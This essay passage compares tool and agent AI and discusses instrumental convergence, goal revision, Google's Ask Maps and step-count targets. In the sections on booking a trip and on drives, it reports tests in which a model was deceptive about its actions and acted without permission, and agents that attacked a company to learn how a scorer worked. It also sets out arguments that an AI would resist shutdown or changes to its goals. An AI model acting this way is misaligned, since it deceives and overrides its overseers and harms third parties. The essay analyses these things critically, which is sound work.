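Bostrom doubted that the first type would stay as harmless as it sounds. Software that searches hard enough for a solution may find one that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended, or one that begins by acquiring more computing power for the search. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern summarizes Bostrom's view of oracles in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. They are comparatively easy to confine, and people can check some of their answers with little effort. But an oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or favour changes that make the world simpler to predict.

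### Why tools might turn into agents

Gwern argues that even if tools are safer, people will not stick with them. A driver, for example, wants directions only to reach her destination, and she would often rather get there without driving.

Keeping a person in the process also takes up a larger share of the total time as the software gets faster. Suppose software takes nine minutes to draw up a plan and a person takes one minute to check it. Dropping the check would save a tenth of the time. If the software later needs six seconds, the job takes 66 seconds with the check, and dropping it makes the job 11 times as fast. Gwern bases this argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step helps less and less as the other steps take up most of the time. A trading firm whose rivals act in microseconds can't wait for a person to approve each order.

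The person may also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to the programs and chose among the moves they suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, a growing share of victories came from human mistakes, including slips of the mouse. This is good evidence about chess, where everyone agrees that the objective is to win. But a driver who rejects an app's fastest route because she wants to see the coast may be correcting the app's objective.

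Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. Because an agent can always decline to act, it can do anything a tool can, and with enough experience it should perform at least as well. It can also choose what to learn from. For example, a medical trial that stops as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients in a fixed-size trial. Similarly, a neural network can concentrate on the important parts of an image, spend longer on hard problems, or select the most informative examples to train on.

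This uses the word "agent" very broadly. A program that chooses which part of a photograph to examine cannot buy a ticket or steer a car. Gwern makes a good case that capable tools will make many internal choices, but Karnofsky wanted to withhold a different kind of choice, the kind that affects the world directly. The proof that an agent performs at least as well as a tool also applies only to the measure its designers gave it. If that measure leaves out something a person cares about, giving the agent more freedom to act can make the outcome worse for her.

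Gwern is more persuasive about how much effect a display can have. Google Maps doesn't control any cars, but its designers expect many drivers to follow its routes, and together those drivers change the traffic. On the village road, an app that only displayed routes slowed down the 600 people who already used the road.

Karnofsky partly changed his mind. In 2016, he wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also expected people to be able to see how an AI system reached its conclusions, but deep learning made that seem extremely hard. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

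### Robotaxis and AI agents

Karnofsky was right that connecting a car to a route planner would not be easy. Dijkstra devised his shortest-path algorithm in 1956, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix only in 2020. But many reasonable people did find the idea tempting, and by spring 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. A reader commenting on Karnofsky had predicted in 2012 that robot cars would be "clearly agents", useful in a way that no amount of question answering could match.

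Turning a navigation app into a robotaxi takes far more than adding one final instruction. If a screen told someone to brake at 65 miles an hour and she took a second and a half to react, the car would travel about 44 metres before she braked. So the software has to steer and brake by itself, and each decision depends on what happened after the last. Choosing the route is less urgent, so a robotaxi company could show it to a passenger and let her reject it before the car sets off. Designers can therefore let people approve some decisions in a system that carries out others on its own.

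Chatbots at first seemed to support Karnofsky. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it could discuss almost anything but mostly replied with text. Within months, programmers were writing software such as AutoGPT, which prompted a language model for the next step, carried out the answer as a command, fed the result back to the model, and repeated the process. This loop is close to Tallinn's trivial master program. Early versions often got stuck, so companies trained models to complete tasks with many steps. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could fill in forms on websites, though it required the user to confirm before it placed an order. By 2026, agents that write and run code were among the leading AI companies' main products.

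In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator had described the same progression on a small scale. He would write a program to answer a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He still got surprises after long experience.

Gwern's economic argument has therefore held up well, at least as an account of what companies build. It has not shown that agents will replace tools everywhere. Most car owners still drive themselves, many with the help of a navigation app. Gwern allowed that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters might slow the change. This makes the prediction hard to refute, because any surviving tool could be a delayed case.

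The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models acquired much of their general knowledge by predicting text, without acting on anything, so broad ability did not require agency from the start. Reinforcement learning then made them much better at long tasks, as Gwern would have expected.

### The remaining defenders

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, rejects the assumption that very capable AI has to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he argued that people first imagined advanced AI by extrapolating from human thought, and should now study the systems that exist. He proposed that AI could develop as a collection of services, each doing a limited task. For a trip, one service might predict traffic, another find routes and a third check them for closed roads, without any of them having a lasting goal of its own.

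Drexler returned to the subject that November in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He wrote that every intelligence people have known arose through evolution, and that this has shaped their intuitions about intelligence in general. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, calls the rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his view.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry draws on Drexler to distinguish two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have drives that persist in every situation and are tied to self-preservation, while digital systems have narrow targets that people program into them. If nobody asks such a system anything, Boudry writes, it will "just sit there impassively". That is true of a language model by itself, but a program like AutoGPT prompts the model again automatically. Software with a narrow target can also do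 plenty of harm if it has the means to pursue that target. Drexler and Boudry give good reasons not to expect software to develop an animal's drives, but people can still combine services without drives into an agent.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a safer alternative to agents: a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Its answers are supposed to depend on the evidence, not on what people might do after reading them. If that worked, the AI would have no incentive to leave out information, such as a plan's toll, to influence people's decisions. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit organization, LawZero, to develop the idea.

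A Scientist AI could also supervise agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and the agent could act only if the estimate fell below a threshold. This approach assumes that people will build agents, but it leaves the judgement about risk to a system with no stake in the result. Somebody would still have to decide which harms count and where to set the threshold.

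Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, made a political case for tool AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, partly by limiting their computing power, and to encourage powerful tools that people can control. He uses "tool" more broadly than Karnofsky did. A robotaxi could qualify even though it acts by itself, because it does little except drive.

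Aguirre's proposal is also an answer to Gwern. If competition pushes companies towards agents even when tools would be safer, that is a reason to regulate the competition. Karnofsky gave a similar answer in 2012 to people who told him that somebody would build an agent to gain power. He thought this called for security measures to stop anyone from doing so.

### The parameter both programs share

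When software shows a person its plan before acting, she has a chance to refuse it. She may not use that chance, and it is worth less if she cannot understand the plan or if the software chose what to show in order to influence her. Still, the chance to refuse protects her, and she loses much of that protection when software acts immediately.

But both of Karnofsky's programs maximize the same parameter P, and showing the result instead of carrying it out does not change who chose P. Suppose a robotaxi company asks a passenger how much a minute is worth to her. She says 50 cents, and the car takes her to the dentist by route B. A driver making the same trip uses an app that defaults to the fastest route, and she follows it down route A without knowing that B exists. The driver can turn off at any junction and the passenger can't, but the passenger has set more of her own objective.

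## How AI agents come to have goals of their own

Karnofsky's tool and his agent both maximize a parameter that somebody gave them. People also worry that AI will "set its own goals", but they use the phrase for three different things. An agent chooses *subgoals* whenever it carries out a task with several steps. Some experimental agents invent tasks for themselves to practise. And philosophers disagree about whether an advanced AI system could revise its *final goal*, the result its designers built it to pursue.

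### Booking a trip for under $900

Suppose a woman tells an AI agent, "Book me a trip to the conference for under $900." No single action will do this, so the agent works out what would have to be true for her to attend, treats each condition as a subgoal, and divides each subgoal until it reaches steps it can take directly, such as running a search or submitting a form. In current agents, a language model usually does this by writing a list of steps and revising it when a step fails.

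The conference runs from nine on Wednesday morning to Friday afternoon. She could fly out on Tuesday, with a return fare of $380 and three hotel nights at $160 each, which is $860 in total. Or she could take an overnight flight that lands at seven on Wednesday, with a return fare of $310 and two hotel nights, which is $630.

Both plans satisfy the request, which doesn't say how to choose between them. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) points out that AI researchers use the word "goal" in two ways. In AI planning, a goal is usually a state of the world that the system either achieves or doesn't, while in other branches of AI it is a quantity to maximize. If the agent treats "under $900" as a condition to meet, the two plans are equally good. If it treats the request as an instruction to save as much money as possible, it will choose the overnight flight, and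 she will arrive at the opening session having hardly slept.

The agent makes several other decisions that she probably never considered:

| Step | What the agent decides | Why she might care |
|---|---|---|
| Read the budget | Whether $900 has to cover taxis | With $50 of taxis, the Tuesday plan costs $910 |
| Choose a fare | Whether she can cancel | A refundable ticket adds $90, which also breaks the limit |
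| Choose a hotel | How close she stays to the other guests | She may be going mainly to meet people |
| Find a discount | Whether to open a loyalty account in her name | The hotel chain gets her personal details |
| Pay | Which card saved in her browser to charge | One of them belongs to her employer |
| Deal with a rejected booking | Whether to stop, ask her or try another way | Another way may involve something she would have refused |

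She would probably be glad to leave most of this to the agent. The hotel is less clear-cut. If she is travelling partly to meet people, a cheap room across town would make that harder, just as booking a concert would have prevented a conversation with an old friend.

The last three rows are mostly about the agent's *scope*, meaning the actions and resources she has authorised for the task. Charging her employer's card would get her to the conference within the budget, and neither the final goal nor the spending limit rules it out. She didn't think to mention it.

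### Why the same subgoals keep appearing

An agent that books trips needs access to accounts, a way to pay, and enough time to finish before someone stops it. An agent that files tax returns or orders groceries needs much the same things. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2008) argued that this overlap makes even harmless goals dangerous in a sufficiently advanced system. He called the tendencies to seek such things "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, not that machines have urges.

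Omohundro's main example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that the robot should protect itself by trying to stay on, because it can't play chess once someone has turned it off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a post on his website, extends the argument to resources. The robot could play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to keep copies of itself in different places, so that losing one would matter less.

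Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those help achieve nearly any final goal. The philosopher Gallow notes that Bostrom is humble about what a superintelligence would want but confident about the means it would use. To examine the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about.

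We might be able to predict something about an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or keep running, and if it keeps running, it can bring about any one of three results. That makes four possible outcomes, including being off. If each is equally likely to be the one its final goal ranks highest, it does better by staying on in three cases out of four. With 99 possible results, that rises to 99 cases out of 100.

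The calculation treats every outcome as equally likely to be the agent's favourite. But developers don't pick goals at random, and an agent they trained to stop when asked is much more likely to stop than one with a random goal. The result also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If the three outcomes differ only in ways that are irrelevant to almost every goal, counting them separately exaggerates the case for staying on.

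Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a Utrecht University project, objects that a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its programmers gave it. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which can choose only legal moves, and about Dijkstra's algorithm, which can choose only routes on its map, so neither can rob a bank or prevent a shutdown. The objection applies much less to agents that can browse the web and run code, because they can create accounts, spend money and start other programs, whether or not anyone had those actions in mind for a particular task.

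A limited goal should also produce limited subgoals. Dennis notes that a planning system's goal might be "enough paper clips" instead of as many as possible. Once it has enough, it has no reason to acquire more wire. The woman's agent needs only $860, and robbing a bank would be a bad way to get her to a conference even if getting her there were all that mattered. This is a good reason to expect modest behaviour from agents with modest tasks, provided that they stop when a result is good enough. An agent that maximizes its probability of success can always do more. If it is 99 per cent sure that the hotel has her reservation, it could raise that to 99.9 per cent by making another one.

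Omohundro's argument applies only if designers haven't counteracted the drives, so better designs might avoid them. In the off-switch game, for example, a machine that was unsure what a person wanted had a reason to let her stop it. The argument is therefore strongest for a capable agent with a wide choice of actions, an open-ended goal and no doubts about that goal. For an AI travel agent, it supports only the smaller conclusion that more money and wider access will usually look useful, so somebody has to decide how much of each the agent may have.

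### Trying to do what the person wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI system aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares such a system to a human assistant doing their best for an employer. This standard doesn't require anyone to list acceptable subgoals in advance. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this kind of alignment *intent alignment* and contrasted systems that have it with ones working at cross purposes to humanity, such as a system whose goal is to fill the long-run future with paper clips when people want to flourish.

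The definition is about what the system is trying to do, so an aligned system can still make mistakes. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its user wants them is aligned even if she doesn't want them. Christiano separates the problem of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out what the right thing is. He expects an aligned system to work on the second problem too, including by clarifying what the person wants, but it may fail, as a human assistant may.

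Intent alignment leaves the agent to choose most of the subgoals. The woman wants a trip and has no opinion about which booking site to use, so an aligned agent may pick any of them. But it may not use every means that works. If the agent had good evidence that she would object to using her employer's card, and used it anyway, it would no longer be trying to do what she wants, even though it got her to the conference. Decisions are harder when she has never thought about the matter and the agent has little evidence of what she would want. It can guess and still count as aligned, although asking her would often be better. Whether even an intent-aligned system might weaken people's ability to choose for themselves is a separate dispute.

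Two cases from 2026 show that an agent given a goal may pursue it by unacceptable means. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model sometimes was deceptive about its actions, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. In the second case, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to do so mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was out of scope.

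In the Hugging Face case, nobody had told the agents to attack a company or study the scorer. They seem to have adopted these as subgoals because they expected them to lead to a passing score. A less reassuring reading is that a passing score had already become their final goal, when their developers wanted them to solve the tasks as set. The two readings are hard to tell apart because an agent that badly wants to finish a task will often behave like one that badly wants a high score.

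Stricter limits can also make an agent give up too easily. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task "hits friction" in *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. If the woman's agent gives up the first time a website rejects her card, she may have to book the trip herself. If it tries every card it can find, it will finish more bookings but sometimes charge her employer. Developers can add rules and requests for approval, but someone still has to decide how persistent the agent should be.

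### Agents that invent their own practice

In all these cases, the work began with a task from a person. Researchers have also built agents that choose their own tasks. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls these agents *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", because they generate their own goals and the signals they learn from. An agent that learns to pursue many goals isn't autotelic if people supply those goals.

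The purpose is to produce broad skills. Children learn a great deal through play that nobody directs, and designers would like software to do the same in places where it receives no outside reward. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes the agent as having three parts:

- a *goal sampler*, which picks a goal at the start of each practice session
- a *policy*, which chooses actions in light of that goal
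- a *reward function*, which scores how well the actions achieved it.

The goal sampler needs a way to pick goals worth practising. CURIOUS, a system that Cédric Colas and colleagues presented in 2019, favours goals on which the agent's success rate is changing. This avoids the problems of selecting only for novelty or only for difficulty. Selecting only for novelty could leave the agent spending all its time watching something random, which is always new and teaches it nothing, and selecting only for difficulty would lead it to impossible tasks.

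CURIOUS controls a simulated robot arm. To see how it works, suppose the arm can practise reaching for a point, pushing a cube, stacking cubes, or moving a cube that is beyond its reach. It chooses at random a fifth of the time and otherwise in proportion to the recent change in its success rate:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for a point | 94% | 96% | 13% |
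| Push a cube | 30% | 48% | 77% |
| Stack cubes | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Move the cube beyond its reach | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The arm mostly practises pushing, the skill it is learning fastest. It still tries stacking occasionally, and will practise it more once it starts to succeed. If its success rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent for stacking but only from 90 to 91 for pushing, and the others don't change, stacking will take up 80 per cent of the next round. The arm never makes more than a few random attempts at the cube beyond its reach. CURIOUS also counts a fall in success as a change, so the arm returns to skills it has begun to lose.

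Two agents that choose goals independently in a shared space may pick goals that they can't both achieve, or that neither can achieve alone. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* deals with this by randomly making one agent the leader. The leader picks its own goal, and the agents exchange messages that help them coordinate.

Goals can also be sentences. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) argues that language suits agents that set their own goals because it is abstract and its parts can be recombined. An agent that has learned to "open the cupboard" and "take the lamp" can set itself the goal "open the cupboard and take the lamp" before it has done the two together.

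Language models have since made it much easier to generate such goals. Voyager, a 2023 system that plays Minecraft, uses the language model GPT-4 to propose the next task based on what the character is carrying and what is nearby. GPT-4 then writes code for the task and checks whether it worked. Voyager stores successful code for reuse.

Absolute Zero, a 2025 method, trains a language model on puzzles that the model writes for itself. In one type, the model writes a short program and an input, a computer runs the program to get the correct output, and the model then tries to predict that output without running the program. The reward for writing a puzzle is one minus the model's success rate at solving it, so a puzzle it solves on one attempt in four earns 0.75. Puzzles it always or never solves earn nothing. These rewards push the model towards writing puzzles that are hard but possible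 for it to solve.

These agents set goals in the sense that nobody decides during training that the arm should push a cube or that the model should attempt a particular puzzle. But people wrote the rule for judging which goals are good, and CURIOUS can't decide that it has learned enough and stop. The main risk is that developers who let a system choose its own practice may not know in advance which skills it will acquire, which is a different problem from an agent misusing a credit card.

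### Revising a final goal

Dennis considers a similar arrangement with higher stakes, in which an agent maximizes paper clips until it judges that the world has enough, then switches to making something else that benefits people. Its goals would keep changing, but it would always choose them to serve humanity. She isn't sure whether its autonomy would be only weak, since most people watching it would probably call it fully autonomous. Totschnig defines full autonomy as deciding one's own final goal, so under that definition the important question would be whether the agent could also give up the aim of serving humanity.

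Many writers on advanced AI think a rational agent would not do this. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig calls their reasoning the *finality argument*:

1. A rational agent judges every action by its current final goal.
2. Replacing that goal is itself an action.
3. After replacing it, the agent would pursue something else, so it would probably achieve less of the original goal.
4. The agent will therefore keep the goal it has.

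Suppose an agent whose goal is to make paper clips expects to make 1,000 if it keeps that goal, but 50 paper clips and 900 staplers if it switches to making staplers. It has to decide before it switches, while it values only paper clips, so it compares 1,000 with 50 and keeps its goal. By the same reasoning, it would try to stop its owner from changing the goal. Omohundro expected almost all self-improving systems to protect their goals this way, though he discussed some exceptions.

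This argument is a reason for both fear and hope. In Bostrom's well-known scenario, a superintelligence with the goal of making paper clips converts the whole universe into them without ever considering whether it has made enough. But if people could give such a system the goal of serving humanity, it would presumably keep that goal too.

Totschnig considers two natural objections to the finality argument and finds neither conclusive. One is that people change their deepest aims, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the argument reply that human motives are an untidy product of evolution, and that such a person never had a single final goal. The other is that reconsidering one's goals seems to be a sign of intelligence. They answer that this may be true only of human intelligence, and Bostrom holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost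 no limit on which final goal it could have.

Totschnig's own objection is that an agent's goal isn't separate from its understanding of the world. He draws on the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asked whether an object still counts as a paper clip once the agent has used up all the paper, and all the people who might have used paper clips, to make more. A superintelligence that decided such objects weren't paper clips would have a reason to stop long before then. Stating the goal in more technical terms would not permanently fix its meaning, because those terms depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. If someone in the eighteenth century had left us a goal that mentioned phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, we would have to decide whether to abandon the goal or work out what they would have wanted had they known better.

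A defender can say that the goal has stayed the same and only its interpretation has changed. Totschnig replies that this makes no practical difference if nobody can predict the interpretation. That seems right, and the problem can also arise with agents that are not superintelligent. Suppose the conference moves online after the woman has asked for her trip. Her agent has to decide whether "a trip to the conference" was about travelling or attending, and her wording doesn't make that clear.

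He also argues that an AI system with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are and know that a goal has force only if some value supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals it considered valid. He thinks this holds whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. He concludes that people needn't fear a machine that makes paper clips forever, but also can't count on such an AI system remaining under their control.

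Totschnig calls this further argument incontrovertible, but it has a gap. An agent could understand that people want reasons for their goals without needing any for its own. A historian can explain why medieval knights cared about honour without caring about it herself. To close the gap, Totschnig would have to show that a general intelligence must be moved by what it knows about values, which Bostrom denies.

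Dennis, replying to Totschnig, finds a different weakness in the finality argument, which shows at most that an agent won't choose an action it *expects* to change its goal. An agent can't predict the world perfectly, so it might still change its goal by accident. Real systems also have limited time and memory, and they often settle for an action that is good enough or avoid a risky one with a higher expected value. Because they don't always choose the action with the highest expected value, she thinks people could well build systems that sometimes change their goals deliberately. The finality argument is therefore a poor guarantee that an AI system would keep a good goal, but her objection doesn't show that a change would be an improvement.

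Dennis is more hopeful than Totschnig about keeping some control. If people could give a system fixed values, it might adopt and drop goals freely while still acting within those values. Researchers have mostly used values to constrain a system's goals. For example, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed an "ethical governor" to veto an autonomous weapon's targeting decisions that break the laws of war. Dennis sees no reason in principle why a system couldn't also use values to select its goals, but in 2020 nobody had a well-understood way to do this, and people would still have to specify the values accurately.

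Totschnig wrote that the systems of his day could keep fixed goals because each understood only a limited domain. A self-driving car that knows only about traffic has no way to conclude that driving is pointless. Language models can now discuss the source of value, so this explanation no longer covers every system. But a model that can argue well against a goal may still pursue it when asked.

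## Software that proposes the goal

A phone that recommends a restaurant has no final goal of its own to revise, but someone's plan for the evening can still come from it. In 2026 Google changed Maps so that people could ask it where to go as well as how to get there.

### From directions to destinations

In March Google launched Ask Maps, a feature that uses its language model, Gemini, to answer questions in conversation, in the United States and India. Some of the questions in Daniel's announcement are quite specific, such as where to find a floodlit public tennis court tonight. Other sample questions are much more open, such as one on Google's help page, "Any fun things to do this weekend within a 15-minute drive?", which specifies little beyond the weekend and the length of the drive.

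Google then extended the feature from suggesting places to arranging things. *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026) describes how it could find a restaurant on a user's way home and put a dish in their cart, leaving them to review and complete the order. Users could also connect their Gmail accounts, an option that is off by default, so that suggestions would take account of their flights and reservations. In November Google added multi-day itineraries and a search of the user's saved lists, according to *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (Steele, 2026). Ask Maps can now also book beauty, pet care and repair appointments, online or by phone, for users in the United States.

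### Somewhere cosy for four at seven

One of Google's examples shows how much of a user's goal such a system fills in. A woman writes that her friends are coming from Midtown East to meet her after work, and asks for a spot with a "cozy aesthetic" and a table for four at seven. Ask Maps suggests places partway between her and her friends that have vegan options. She didn't mention vegan food, but the software inferred from her history that she would want it.

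| Part of the objective | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Meeting her friends tonight, with a table for four at seven | The woman |
| A place partway between them | The woman said where her friends were coming from, and the software turned this into a condition |
| Vegan options | Places she searched for or saved |
| What counts as cosy | Her word, which the software matches to other people's reviews and photos |
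| How much cosiness is worth in distance, price or food | Google's ranking, apart from anything her history contributes |
| How many places she sees, and in what order | Google's ranking |

In *Google Maps gets conversational with Gemini-powered "Ask Maps"*, Jacobs reports that Andrew Duchi, a Google product manager, gave reporters nearly the same example, except that the user asks for a vegetarian restaurant herself. The two requests could easily produce the same list, but in the first one the software, not the user, supplied the vegetarian condition.

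A condition the software infers can decide the result. Suppose a wine bar scores 9 for cosiness and 2 for vegan food, and a café scores 6 and 9. If a vegan food point counts half as much as a cosiness point, the café wins by 10.5 to 10. If it counts a quarter as much, the bar wins by 9.5 to 8.25. The woman set neither weight. She may have searched for vegan restaurants only because a cousin was visiting last month, and her search history would look the same.

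She is more likely to catch this mistake than a badly chosen *w*. Ask Maps gives a reason for each place it suggests, according to BitCity's *Google* (2026), an Italian article on the feature's arrival in Italy. If the reason mentions vegan food, she can reply that nobody tonight is vegan. She is less likely to notice that the inferred condition has removed a place from the list.

Google has expanded the user data behind these inferences. Jacobs writes that at launch, Google said its recommendations used only Maps data. By November, Google's help page also listed Search history and connected apps for users who had enabled personalized recommendations. Those users can turn the setting off or delete their history.

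Google has published less about the ranking. In its general advice on local search, Google tells businesses that results depend mainly on relevance, distance and popularity, and that it tries to keep the details confidential so that the system stays fair. Search Engine Journal's *Google Maps Launches AI Conversational Search With Ask Maps* treats the signals behind Ask Maps' recommendations as an open question.

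The list is also short. BitCity, a marketing firm that helps businesses get noticed, reports early tests by Claudia Tomina, a local-search specialist, in which an answer usually contained three to eight businesses. Given the source, those figures are only a rough guide. Search Engine Land's *Google Ask Maps is moving from listings to recommendations* describes tests with plumbers, electricians and heating engineers in which Ask Maps often narrowed the options and described firms by qualities such as honesty. A user can check a firm's distance on the map, but she has to rely on the summary for a plumber's honesty because she can't check it before he arrives.

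Two neighbours may also get different suggestions for the same question, which makes it harder for them to learn from each other what they have missed. Google's help page recommends asking several versions of a question. That is sensible for planning a honeymoon, but few people will do it when deciding on dinner.

### Whether a restaurant can pay to be the answer

Duchi told reporters in March that paid listings did not currently affect Ask Maps' ranking or suggestions. He and Daniel declined to discuss how Google might make money from the feature later. Manila Bulletin's *Google overhauls its Maps app adding in more AI features* (2026) records the same refusal when a reporter asked whether businesses could eventually pay for a better chance of appearing.

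Google does not seem to have changed this policy since. PPC Land's *Google Maps gains food ordering through Square and Toast* noted that the August announcement did not mention sponsored placement, and Steele's report on the November features does not mention it either. In the August announcement, Google also did not disclose whether it earns anything when someone orders food through Maps.

Elsewhere, Google already sells something close to a paid recommendation. Ordinary ads in Maps appear as square pins or beside a "Sponsored" label, according to Google's *About ads in Maps*. In AI Mode, its conversational search, Google went further with a format called Highlighted Answers, which puts ads inside the list of recommendations, for instance when someone asks about language apps before a trip (Search Engine Journal, *Google Expands AI Mode With New Ad Placements For Advertisers*). Google says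 these ads will carry the "Sponsored" label. In November it began extending ads in AI Mode to more than ten countries, according to Osmundson (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads*.

This suggests that Google has no objection in principle to selling a place in a list of AI recommendations, though it doesn't show that ads are coming to Ask Maps. A label would let the woman looking for a table give less weight to the restaurant that paid, but she still wouldn't know which restaurant it had replaced. Losing one suggestion matters more when there are only three than when there are thirty.

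### Where a step target comes from

A fitness tracker gives its wearer a target every morning without being asked, unlike Ask Maps, which responds only to questions. The wearer may never have considered whether the target is the right one.

The best-known target, 10,000 steps a day, comes from a pedometer that the Japanese company Yamasa began selling in 1965 as the Manpo-kei, or "10,000-step meter". Good evidence about the number came much later. *Association of Step Volume and Intensity With All-Cause Mortality in Older Women* (I-Min Lee and colleagues, 2019) followed 16,741 women with an average age of 72 for about four years. Women who took around 4,400 steps a day had a 41 per cent lower death rate than those who took around 2,700. The rate kept falling until about 7,500 steps, then levelled off. Some of the difference probably isn't due to walking, since healthy women find it easier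 to walk, but the results show no special benefit at 10,000 steps.

Many trackers now adjust the target to the wearer. Marc Adams and colleagues have tested a simple method that ranks a person's last nine daily step totals and sets the next day's target at the 60th percentile. Suppose a woman's totals, from lowest to highest, are 3,200, 4,100, 4,800, 5,000, 5,600, 6,100, 6,900, 7,400 and 9,000. The 60th percentile is the sixth value, so her target is 6,100, which she reached on four of the nine days. If she walks 7,800 steps tomorrow and the 4,100-step day drops out of the record, the sixth value becomes 6,900, and that is her new target. The target would fall again after a few days of low totals.

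Choosing the percentile means judging how hard she ought to push herself. At the 90th percentile, her first target would have been 9,000, which she managed once. The rule also has no upper limit, so her target will keep rising as long as she keeps beating it, however much she already walks.

Mo Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested a more elaborate version in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals Delivered Through a Mobile Phone App*. Their program used inverse reinforcement learning, the technique that recovers a driver's weights from her routes, to model how each person responded to targets. It then chose targets meant to be challenging but realistic. After a period of measurement, the researchers randomly assigned 34 people to these personalized targets and 30 to a constant target of 10,000 steps. Ten weeks later, average daily steps had fallen by 390 in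 the personalized group and by 1,350 in the constant group, a difference of 960 (95 per cent confidence interval 90 to 1,830).

So the personal targets probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to substantial. In a larger trial, reported in *Adaptive Goal Setting and Financial Incentives* (2017), Adams's group gave 96 inactive adults either percentile targets or a fixed target of 10,000 steps for four months, along with small payments. People with the fixed target increased their walking by more on average, 2,630 steps a day against 2,149, although this difference could easily be chance. But their gains also faded faster. Their daily count fell by about 18 steps each day, compared with about 8 for people with percentile targets. Over 100 days, that is a drop of roughly 1,800 steps a day against 800, and the percentile group was doing better by the end.

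Every group in both trials had a target, so the trials compare ways of setting a target but can't show that having one is worthwhile. They also measured movement, which is only part of what people want when they buy a tracker.

### Value capture

Suppose a woman buys a step tracker because she wants to feel healthier. Two months later she is walking round her kitchen at 11.40 at night to make up the last 600 steps, although she is tired and has to be up at six. She skipped a swim that morning because the tracker doesn't count strokes as steps.

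The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*, in a 2024 paper of that name. On his account, it happens in three stages:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. She enters a setting that offers her a simplified version of them, usually a number.
3. The simplified version takes over her practical reasoning.

The third stage separates value capture from ordinary incentives. If an academic chases citations to win promotion but privately cares whether her work is true, she has a bad incentive. Her values are captured once she feels that a paper nobody cites has failed.

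Nguyen argues that this is harmful because of where such numbers come from. An institution needs a measure that works the same way for everybody and that people can compare without knowing the background. A step count meets this need very well because sensors can collect it from millions of wrists, and 8,000 steps means the same in Osaka as in Leeds. But a measure has these advantages because it leaves out whatever is particular to one person, such as a bad knee, a love of swimming or a friend who prefers to sit and talk. A woman who adopts the step count as her standard gets a value designed for somebody else's purposes. She also stops adjusting her values in light of how her life is going.

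He uses the example of law school rankings, drawing on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings became dominant, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because schools differed in what they were good at. With a single list, many just tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them, though nobody had ordered them to want this.

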